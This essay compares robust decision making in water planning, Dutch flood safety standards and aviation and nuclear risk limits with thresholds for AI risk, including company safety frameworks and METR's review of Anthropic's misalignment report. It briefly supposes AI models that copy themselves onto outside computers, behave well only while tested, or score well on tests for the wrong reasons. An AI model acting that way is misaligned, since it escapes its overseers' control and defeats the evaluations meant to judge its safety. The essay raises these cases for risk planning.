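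The plan therefore starts with maintaining and raising the existing defenses. Later steps include improving the Thames Barrier or building a new one farther downstream. If the water rises faster than expected, the Agency can bring these steps forward or move to a pathway designed for higher levels. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defenses and development along the river. In a 2023 update, the Agency moved the date for raising defenses upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and set 2040 as the deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier.

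A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the next step. If a defense stops meeting its target when the sea has risen by L, the sea rises by r each year, and the replacement takes T years to build, construction has to start when the rise reaches

L − rT.

Suppose a flood barrier is adequate until the sea has risen by 100 centimeters, and replacing it would take 20 years. Work has to start at 80 centimeters if the sea is rising by 1 centimeter a year, and at 60 if it might rise by 2. A stricter flood target would lower the 100-centimeter limit, so work would have to start even earlier.

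The case for triggers is strongest when the alternative is a plan that never changes. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, test its 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. The plan counted as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 futures. The main cause was a combination of at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

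The analysts then kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This reduced failures to about 30. The agency also decided to expand water recycling and store more water in wet years, which reduced failures to 25.

Triggers can also go off too soon or too late. In Bloom's simulations of the Colorado River, more sensitive triggers led to fewer missed targets but a wider range of possible costs. Planners have to decide how many false alarms they will accept, which depends on how bad a missed warning would be. The arrangement fails altogether if the danger arrives faster than anyone can respond, or if the people in charge ignore the trigger.

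### When the measure of robustness changes

There are many ways to measure robustness, and they can favor different plans. Suppose three plans would meet these percentages of the demand for water in five futures:

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 85 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 50 |

Each plan comes first on at least one reasonable measure:

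| Measure | Best plan | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in its worst future | A | 65% |
| Highest average | B | 76% |
| Smallest maximum regret | C | 20 points |
| Most futures with at least 60% of demand met | A | 5 of 5 |
| Most futures with at least 80% of demand met | B | 3 of 5 |

Raising the target from 60% to 80% moves plan A from first place to last. A 60% target may be right if a city can ration water without much harm, but it is clearly too low if hospitals and power stations would have to close below 80%. The planners can't use the model to determine which of these is true, although they may be able to find out by asking the people who depend on the water.

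In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman and colleagues (2015) studied four North Carolina cities that share a regional water system. They compared several measures of robustness, including ones based on regret and ones based on meeting targets, and found that different measures and methods led to substantially different plans. The researchers recommended setting targets for several results at once, after careful discussion with the people responsible for the system, and searching for good plans by computer instead of relying on a short list.

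In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail and colleagues (2018) examined why the measures disagree, using water supply in Adelaide, the operation of a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine. A measure can use either results or regrets, concentrate on bad futures or include all of them, and reward a high average or a narrow spread. Two measures that make similar choices tend to rank plans similarly. Most sensible measures will also agree when one plan is better than another in every future. They disagree mainly in the cases where planners need help, when one plan is better in some futures and worse in others.

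Robustness also has a downside. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three ways of finding plans for an imaginary town that releases pollution into a lake. Polluting brings economic benefits, but too much can permanently change the lake. The first method searched for plans that did well in a single future and only then tested them in others. The second repeated the search in several difficult futures. The third searched for robust plans from the start.

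Methods that incorporated robustness more fully into the search produced plans that were more robust when tested in a larger set of futures but did worse in the individual reference futures. Letting the town adjust its pollution over time made plans more robust but did not remove this trade-off. Bartholomew and Kwakkel thought the second method was a practical compromise.

The trade-off doesn't show whether robustness is worth the lost income. It may not be if the reference future is very likely and the lake is easy to restore. If the lake could be ruined forever, the town might give up a lot of income to protect it.

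### Whether RDM improves decisions

Lempert (2025), one of RDM's developers, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that deep-uncertainty methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. There is some evidence about how people use these methods, but very little about whether their decisions turn out better.

In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (Gong et al., 2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. Some saw the results as a set of scenarios, and others saw them as forecasts with probabilities. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether the scenario format improved their choices depends on how much attention the worst cases deserved.

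Other evaluations have asked water managers and workshop participants what they understood and found useful. An analysis is unlikely to help if nobody understands it, but people can find a method useful and still make bad decisions with it.

The fall from 120 failures to 25 in Southern California is also weaker evidence than it seems. The analysts compared the plans in the same model and the same 200 futures they had used to find the original plan's weaknesses. As with the optimizer's curse, the plan that looks best in a test is likely to do less well outside it. Testing the final plan in new futures would help correct for this, but not for errors in the model.

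The most persuasive example may be one in which RDM exposed a bad assumption. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the federal government shares the cost of insuring property against very large terrorist attacks. Two federal agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues, both had assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The law saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption about that share other than zero.

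Congress renewed the law. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but we can't know whether Congress would have renewed the law without it. A conventional analyst could also have corrected the mistake by giving some probability to a bailout. RDM's advantage was leading the analysts to vary an assumption that others had left fixed.

The Colorado River is a harder test of RDM. The 2012 study warned of serious danger if a drought cut the river's average flow below 13 million acre-feet a year, and the average from 2012 to 2021 was below that. In August 2026, according to the Department of the Interior, the two main reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the lowest total since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The warning was correct, but it evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline. This doesn't show that RDM failed, because the main operating rules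 dated from 2007, before the study, and the analysts couldn't make anyone use less water.

A proper test would compare similar agencies that did and didn't use RDM, and follow them for decades. It would have to separate the effects of RDM from the effects of weather and better management, since well-run agencies may be more likely to try new methods. Until someone does this, the case for RDM rests mainly on the quality of the reasoning it encourages.

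### Proposals to use RDM for AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the companies building the most advanced AI systems plan mainly to prevent disasters and have done too little to prepare in case prevention fails. Their policies do include triggers, such as a level of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. But each company mostly writes its own triggers, and few deal with failures that spread from one area to another, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems.

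Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around disputed forecasts, and proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to apply it. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. In one, a model copies itself onto outside computers but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

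The registry could reveal, before an emergency, problems that no company would notice alone. For example, an AI company might plan to have its cloud provider shut down a stolen model, while the provider plans to wait for a government order. But companies have reasons to resist. Preparation is expensive, most of the benefits go to others, and a published trigger limits a company's freedom to respond to its competitors. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing resources.

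The registry uses RDM's stress tests and triggers, but it isn't a full RDM analysis because it has no model to calculate outcomes. Some advocates want to build one that simulates how governments, companies and users respond to one another, then use it to search for policies that do well in tens of thousands of futures.

It would be hard to know whether to trust such a model. Engineers can check a simulation of the Colorado River against a century of flow records, and Robalino and Lempert could discard combinations of inputs that didn't reproduce the past. There is no comparable record of advanced AI systems escaping human control. If the modelers leave out the possibility that an AI behaves well only while people are testing it, simulating a million futures won't reveal that weakness.

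Targets are also easier to set for water than for AI risk. Planners can measure the level of Lake Powell and check whether a plan keeps it above 3,500 feet. There is no agreed measure of whether an AI system will remain under control. A plan could set a target for test scores, but a system could score well for the wrong reasons, so meeting the target might not make anyone safer.

Water managers also get many chances to learn, because they make new decisions about the reservoirs every year and compare the results with what they expected. Mengesha notes that AI may leave less time for this, because failures could be more severe and people would have to respond faster. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and new safeguards take a year to build. The ability will double three times in that year, so the trigger for building them has to be at one eighth of the dangerous level.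 Many people may still think the danger is remote at that point, so the measurement has to be good enough to convince them.

These differences are smaller for some AI risks than for others. A government could use RDM to plan for AI-assisted fraud or attacks on hospital computers, where it can count incidents, measure how quickly services recover, and improve its plans after each failure. It could do much less of this when planning for loss of control.

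The largest difference from AI risk is that most failures in water planning are recoverable. If Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet, farms and cities may suffer badly, but people can ration water, pay for other supplies and wait for wetter years. A plan that misses its target in 50 of 1,000 futures could therefore be excellent. But if those 50 futures end in human extinction, planners need some idea of how likely they are and how much extinction risk is acceptable, not just how many there are.

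## Fixed safety limits compared with cost-benefit analysis in flood protection

Dutch law has set numerical limits on flood risk since 1958. More than half of the Netherlands could flood, and each area has a legal standard for how often its defenses may fail. The Dutch have set these standards both by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of stronger dikes with the expected losses they prevent, and by deciding directly how much risk any resident should have to bear.

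### The best probability of a flood

On February 1, 1953, a storm broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died, and the damage came to about 10% of the country's yearly output. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But in 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder showed that high tides have no apparent upper limit. Each equal increase in height makes them rarer by the same factor, so no dike is completely safe.

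After the flood, the government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians for help. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, Van Dantzig (1956) looked for the dike height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of floods. TU Delft's textbook page *Optimization Example* gives a simple version of the calculation.

Let h be the height of the dike and P the chance that the sea rises above it in a given year. On the Dutch coast,

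P = e^(−(h − A)/B),

where A and B are constants that come from records of high tides. B measures how widely the water levels spread. If B is 0.33 meters, every extra 23 centimeters of dike halves the chance of a flood.

Suppose that raising the dike costs I′ per meter and that a flood does damage D. The expected loss is then PD a year. Dividing by the discount rate r turns this stream of yearly losses into a single sum today. Leaving out fixed costs, the total to minimize is

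I′h + PD/r.

A little extra height costs I′ per meter. It also lowers P at a rate of P/B per meter, which saves PD/(Br). The dike is high enough when the cost equals the saving, so

P = I′Br/D.

The best flood probability is therefore higher where dikes are more expensive and lower where a flood would do more damage. For South Holland, the commission used I′ = 40.1 million guilders, B = 0.33 meters, r = 0.015 and D = 24.2 billion guilders. These values give an annual flood probability of about 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000, and a dike height of 5.83 meters.

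Van Dantzig had no good figure for the value of the lives a flood would take, so he tried doubling the figure for material damage. This adds about a million guilders for each person who died in 1953. (His article gives 100,000, but 1.5 to 2 billion guilders divided by 1,800 deaths is about ten times that.) Doubling the damage halves the optimal flood probability, but this only requires raising the dike another 23 centimeters, which costs about 9 million guilders. People could therefore disagree widely about the value of a life and still want almost the same dike height.

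He also doubted whether expected value was the right basis for the decision. It doesn't account for how widely the losses might vary, and a country may not face enough comparable risks for good and bad luck to even out. He used expected value mainly to keep the analysis simple. To be safe, he chose pessimistic values for the constants he was unsure of. With every constant at its worst realistic value, the dike had to be 6.73 meters high, but he thought about 6 meters was enough.

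Politicians chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for South Holland. This was the probability of the water level the dikes had to withstand, not of a flood. Eijgenraam (2006) explains in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the commission guessed floods would be 12.5 times rarer than such water levels, which would make the probability of a flood 1 in 125,000 a year.

The guess was far too optimistic, because water can seep under a dike and carry away sand until the dike collapses, without reaching the top. TU Delft reports that river dikes built for a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,250 often had about a 1-in-100 chance of failing, which is more than ten times as high. The law had limited the probability of water exceeding the design level, which engineers could easily calculate, rather than the probability of the dike failing.

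### Why a fixed probability goes out of date

Multiplying both sides of van Dantzig's formula by D gives PD = I′Br, where PD is the expected yearly loss. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the damage, so the expected yearly loss should stay constant (at about 200,000 guilders in South Holland) and the flood probability should fall as the damage grows. By the early 2000s, the Dutch economy was about five times as large as in 1953. If the damage from a flood had grown by the same factor and nothing else had changed, the best probability would have fallen from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 625,000, and the dike would have needed to be 53 centimeters higher.

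Van Dantzig allowed for growing wealth by subtracting its growth rate from the interest rate to get r. But he assumed that each renewal would return the dikes to the same flood probability. Eijgenraam calls this solution "both incomplete and wrong". If wealth grows at the interest rate, r is zero and the formula requires an infinitely high dike. It makes more sense to build a reasonable dike now and a higher one later, when there is more to protect.

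Raising a dike has large fixed costs, so it is cheaper to raise it rarely and in big steps. The flood probability drops sharply after each step, then slowly rises as the sea rises and the land sinks. In Eijgenraam's solution, the expected yearly loss moves between two fixed levels, while the flood probabilities at those levels fall over time. Using van Dantzig's own data, he found that the dikes of Central Holland should be raised by 129 centimeters every 73 years. Van Dantzig's method gives 75 centimeters every 75 years, which offsets the rising sea and sinking land but not growing wealth.

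Van Dantzig's pessimistic forecast of growth in expected flood losses turned out to be nearly right because two errors canceled out. He had assumed the water would rise by a meter per century relative to the dikes and that wealth would grow by 2% a year. Over the next 50 years, the water rose at about 22 centimeters per century, but the economy grew by about 3.8% a year. Without new dikes, expected losses would have grown by 4.4% a year, close to the 4.6% he had assumed.

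### The proposal to make every standard ten times stricter

In 2008, the Second Delta Committee, a state committee, recommended making every flood standard at least ten times stricter, mainly because population and wealth had grown since 1953. Greater potential damage justifies a lower probability of flooding, but tightening every standard by the same factor makes sense only if the old standards were right relative to one another, and the committee hadn't compared the costs and benefits. Meeting the stricter standards would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion.

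In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014) used a computer model to find the plan for each of the country's 53 large protected areas that minimized the sum of building costs and expected losses. Each plan set when, where and by how much to raise the dikes over at least 300 years. To supply the data, researchers estimated the cost of 20 possible height increases for each of 652 dike sections and used more than 600 simulated floods to estimate damage and deaths.

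The researchers used a survey to estimate the value of each life saved in the model. For example, if people would pay €9 a year to cut their yearly risk of dying in a flood from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the value is €9 divided by the reduction in risk, 0.000009, or €1 million for each death prevented. The estimate from the survey was about €6 million, compared with the €2.5 million that Dutch analysts used for road safety. Eijgenraam and colleagues attribute the difference to people having no direct control over flood protection and seeing it as the government's job.

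Stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse valleys, some areas near Rotterdam, and the south of Flevoland, which includes the fast-growing city of Almere. Limiting the work to these regions would cost €3.7 billion, which is €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. This would give up some safety, but it would provide two thirds of the full plan's benefits for about a third of its cost. Investment in these regions would return at least 5.5% in its first year, compared with an average of about 1% elsewhere.

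Kind, in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, compares three areas that show why damage alone is a poor guide:

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Best yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of South Holland near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe and nearby polders | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
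| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in Zutphen would do less than a tenth as much damage as one in the Betuwe. But Zutphen costs only about 4% as much to protect, so it should have the stricter standard. The first Delta Commission calculated costs and benefits only for Central Holland, then set the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage.

Kind found that the old standards were too low along the Rhine and Meuse and relatively high in the north and southwest. Damage depends on how deep the water gets, and a flood can be four to five meters deep along the rivers but is shallower in most coastal areas. People had assumed instead that the lowest land was in the most danger. The river standards also came from a 1993 committee that worried about the environmental damage from dike building and considered nothing stricter than 1 in 1,250.

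These results are uncertain because many of the inputs are uncertain. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. For a best standard of 1 in 2,000, the 80% confidence interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The 90% interval spanned a factor of ten, as large as the change the committee wanted.

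The analysis was therefore much better for deciding where to spend money than for finding the exact best probability, but it was strong evidence against the committee's plan. In Friesland and Groningen, for example, the existing standard was 1 in 4,000, and Kind's best estimates were between 1 in 400 and 1 in 800. A tenfold increase would have made the standard 50 to 100 times stricter than those estimates, a gap far too large for the uncertainty to explain.

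Risk-averse people will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a disaster. Kind added 8% to material damage for this reason, assuming that the government would compensate victims for 75% of their losses. If it compensated them for only 50%, the addition would be 41%. The best dike therefore depends partly on an assumed level of compensation that Dutch law does not guarantee.

The government accepted the main results in 2012, and the chairman of the Second Delta Committee later agreed with them too.

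### The same minimum protection for everyone

The standards that took effect in 2017 combine cost-benefit analysis with limits on the risk of death. ENW, a Dutch expert network on flood protection, describes how this works. Nobody living behind the main defenses should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. That chance is

individual risk = P × m × (1 − e),

where P is the probability of a flood, m is the share of people present who would die, and e is the share who would leave in time. If 1% would die and nobody could leave, the highest acceptable flood probability is 1 in 1,000. In a small, deep polder (an area of low land surrounded by dikes) that fills quickly, 10% might die, so the limit would be 1 in 10,000.

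The planners calculated this limit and the cost-benefit optimum for each of 234 stretches of flood defense, then started from the stricter of the two. In effect, they minimized costs subject to a chance constraint. They also examined group risk, the chance of a flood that kills many people at once, and factored it in for six stretches in the southwest. Once all the defenses comply, the yearly chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people should be about 1 in 100,000.

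Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, attribute about 70% of the new standards to cost-benefit analysis and about 20% to the analysis of risks to life. ENW puts the share determined by the individual limit higher, at about a third.

The individual limit matters most where few people live. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* distinguishes the total effect of a risk from its distribution among people, and cost-benefit analysis measures only the total. Suppose 200 people live in a deep polder where a flood would kill 10% of them and do €50 million of other damage. The yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, so each resident has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in one, ten times the limit. Making floods ten times rarer would save an average of 0.018 lives a year. The benefit, including the other damage avoided,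 would be about €166,000 a year at the €6.7 million per life used for the new standards. That is worth about €3 million today at the official discount rate of 5.5%.

If the work costs €10 million, it fails the cost-benefit test, but the same work would pass easily if ten times as many people and buildings were behind the dike. The 200 residents would have to live with ten times the risk only because they have fewer neighbors. They can't build the dike themselves, and the government decides how safe it is, so it seems fair to guarantee them a minimum level of protection.

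Someone maximizing expected value could reply that the same €10 million might save more lives elsewhere. This is a real drawback of the limit, and the Dutch were willing to spend only so much on equal safety. Bos and Zwaneveld report that a limit of 1 in a million would have required another €5 billion of investment. The fairness argument concerns how risk is shared, so it applies less to a disaster that would kill everyone.

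The limit is more like a goal with a deadline than a ban, because many people still live behind dikes that don't meet it. According to the government's Deltaprogramma, 80% of people had the required protection in 2020, and the share should reach 83% in 2030 and 100% by 2050.

The law also requires a review every twelve years, which gives the government a chance to correct outdated standards. According to a briefing published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the first review found that the vast majority of the standards were robust.

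### Why limits on flood probability can discourage other protection

*Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) describes a different problem. People planning dike improvements tend to drop or never consider measures that would reduce flood damage, because such measures don't help to meet a standard for the probability of flooding. This is a premise of the article, not a measured result, but it is plausible.

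Suppose a flood would do €10 billion of damage, its yearly probability is 1 in 3,000, and the standard is 1 in 10,000. Planners could spend the same amount of money in two ways:

| Measure | Yearly flood probability | Damage from a flood | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the dike | 1 in 10,000 | €10 billion | €1 million |
| Limit the damage | 1 in 3,000 | €2 billion | €0.67 million |

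The second measure has the higher expected value but does not meet the standard. A real measure might reduce both the probability of a flood and the damage it causes. For example, a dike with a clay core breaks more slowly than one with a sand core and leaves a smaller gap, so less water gets through.

This problem arises when planners use today's assumptions to convert the limit on individual risk into a fixed flood probability. Later improvements in evacuation then don't count until someone revises the standard. The limit's own formula includes deaths and evacuation, so if 90% of residents could leave in time, the acceptable flood probability would be ten times as high. The standards also ignore people escaping to a higher floor. In a 2026 answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that this makes the standards conservative.

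Den Heijer and colleagues propose recalculating the best flood probability for each new design. They adapted van Dantzig's formula to include waves, rising water and economic growth, and its results agreed well with the detailed model's for 73 stretches of dike. Planners could then get credit for reducing damage without running the detailed model again. But it would also be easier for them to argue for a weaker standard than it is when the number is fixed.

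### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation uses much smaller probabilities. For large passenger aircraft, US and European guidance requires each type of catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures of aircraft systems. This gave a total of about one in 10 million per flight-hour for such failures. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 types of catastrophic failure and divided the total equally among them.

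Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers instead test its parts and calculate how failures could combine. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and only losing both in the same hour would be catastrophic. The probability of that is one in 10 billion per hour, well within the limit of one in a billion. But if 1% of failures disable both systems at once, the probability rises to about one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. As with the Dutch river dikes, a calculation can make the risk look very low because it leaves out the most likely way to fail.

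British nuclear regulators use two levels for the annual risk that a person outside a nuclear site will die from an accident there, an upper level of 1 in 10,000 and a lower level of 1 in a million. Operators that meet the upper level must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Below the lower level, regulators normally don't press for further improvements, although the legal duty still applies.

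Suppose a safety measure costs £2 million and would prevent expected harm worth £1 million. A standard cost-benefit analysis rejects it, but an operator might have to adopt it under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The law doesn't set an exact ratio, so operators and regulators have to use judgment. With a fixed limit alone, an operator who had just met it would have no reason to reduce risk further. ALARP provides a reason, and it covers measures that make accidents less harmful as well as those that prevent them.

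People can check compliance with these limits because each one specifies a harm and a unit of exposure, such as a year or a flight-hour. ENW defines a flood as water averaging at least 20 centimeters deep across a postal district. Less extreme events also provide plenty of evidence. Gauges record every high tide, engineers can test aircraft parts until they fail, and investigators can study minor incidents before a major accident happens.

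Estimating the most extreme risks still requires extrapolation. Van Dantzig's tide records began in 1888, so they couldn't directly confirm a probability of 1 in 125,000 a year. When his colleagues looked only at the kind of storm that causes the highest floods, their estimate of the extra height that halves the probability of a flood rose from 21 to 25 centimeters. If nothing else in the formula changes, the estimated probability of a flood over a 5.83-meter dike is almost eight times as high with the second figure. Engineers can narrow this uncertainty with longer records and better models of how dikes fail.

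## How much AI risk to accept: fixed limits and expected-utility models

AI developers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe the way Dutch engineers estimate the chance of a flood, because they have no data comparable to a century of tide records. AI policy still relies heavily on thresholds, but most of them apply to something easier to measure than risk. Some researchers have instead calculated how much risk the benefits of AI could justify.

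### Computing power, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model is subject to additional rules. The EU's AI Act treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a possible source of "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order from 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*).

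A **capability threshold** is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold limits the probability of the harm itself.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how measures of computation, capabilities and risk fit together. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, but this is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be, so it can show which models need a closer look but not which are safe to release. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm, and developers can test for them. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. Because risk estimates take all of this into account, they are the most relevant of the three measures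 but also the least reliable.

Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. For example, a government might decide that a new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts might estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a model able to troubleshoot laboratory work would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That model would add about 0.2 percentage points, twice the limit. Safeguards that stop three quarters of the groups from getting this help would reduce the increase to 0.05 points. The ability to troubleshoot laboratory work would then become the capability threshold, and any model that reached it would need those safeguards. If only five groups would attempt an attack, the same model would be within the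 limit without any safeguards.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold stricter than necessary.

### The case for and against limiting risk directly

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they apply to harm to the public rather than a proxy for it. They can also use the same units for different dangers, so a company can compare its precautions against cyberattacks with its precautions against biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a threshold. Applying the same threshold to every danger also doesn't guarantee that money does the most good, because some risks cost far more to reduce than others. The same weakness affected the Dutch plan to make every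 flood standard ten times stricter.

Other arguments for limits concern how companies behave. A limit requires a company to act on its risk estimates. Setting the limit in advance also prevents the company from looking at an estimate first and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. A limit leaves developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards, while rules that require particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

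The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Among the reasons are the lack of past incidents and the fact that companies know what their models can do but governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them. Critics also point out that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count. Regulators could include only harms that follow directly from developing or using a model, which would cover a terrorist attack but not the loss of jobs to AI.

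Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means deciding how much to value a human life or future generations. Other industries don't offer a single standard to copy. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. But companies already make this decision every time they release a powerful model, usually without saying so.

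Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. Crossing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. It might also require more tests involving outsiders. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lenient if it distrusts those estimates or if the capability is very useful.

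This flexibility is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it undermines one of the best arguments for having a limit. A company that can set the limit aside because the benefits are large, or because it doubts the numbers, can still talk itself into the answer it wants. This is less of a problem if a regulator decides, since the regulator doesn't profit from the release.

### Thresholds since 2024

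Three companies had published capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote, and 16 had promised at a summit in Seoul to set out what would count as intolerable risk. By January 2026, many more had published safety frameworks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared how companies address cyberattacks in these frameworks. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it would enable someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Meta describes outcomes instead, such as an automated attack on a well-defended network. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but hadn't specified a threshold, and no set of thresholds was generally accepted.

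Jackson and colleagues criticize many of these thresholds as poorly connected to evidence about real attacks. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. A network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) might include how convincing AI makes the messages, how many more it lets criminals send, and how well filters work. When new evidence changes one of these probabilities, analysts can recalculate the overall risk and compare it with a limit.

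The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define measurable risk tiers. The tiers must refer to capabilities and can include risk estimates, but each developer chooses its own tiers. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, didn't set common limits either. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

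In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm as still unsolved. They note that capability thresholds work badly for harms that don't show up in tests of a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. They also think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. Replacing thresholds with expected value would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

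Anthropic's safety policy shows how a threshold works in practice. Its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current models. Counting expected progress makes sense because a threshold has to leave time to prepare. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test result, and the company making it has a stake in whether the threshold is met.

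The other event was a review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR guessed that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

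Whether a model in this position passes a risk threshold depends on which estimate is used. If the limit is 1%, the best guess is 0.5%, and the evidence can't exclude 5%, the model passes on the best guess but fails on the highest plausible estimate. A rule that doesn't specify which estimate applies leaves the decision to whoever applies the rule. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also stop holding once the models become capable enough.

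### Pressure to produce low estimates

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate that the risk is below the limit. If the evidence is compatible with a risk anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, the developer can choose assumptions that give 0.9% and pass a 1% limit without saying anything clearly false. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that outsiders help to make them. It would also be harder for anyone to aim for a particular total if different people estimated different steps, such as the chance that terrorists acquire a dangerous pathogen and the chance that they succeed in releasing it.

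This doesn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If an attack takes five steps and each has a 40% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is about 1%. If every assessor estimates 30% for each step instead, the result is about 0.24%. The assessors also have to estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, because terrorists who have succeeded at the first four are probably better than average at the fifth.

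Expected-value calculations are open to the same pressure, and they give a developer more to adjust, because it can exaggerate the benefits as well as understate the risk. This is a reason to want independent estimates under either rule. In November 2026, for example, METR, an outside reviewer, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

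### Measuring risk from a moving baseline

Many developers estimate a model's **marginal risk**, which is how much it adds to the risk that would exist without it. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, since no developer can be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues add that developers should measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

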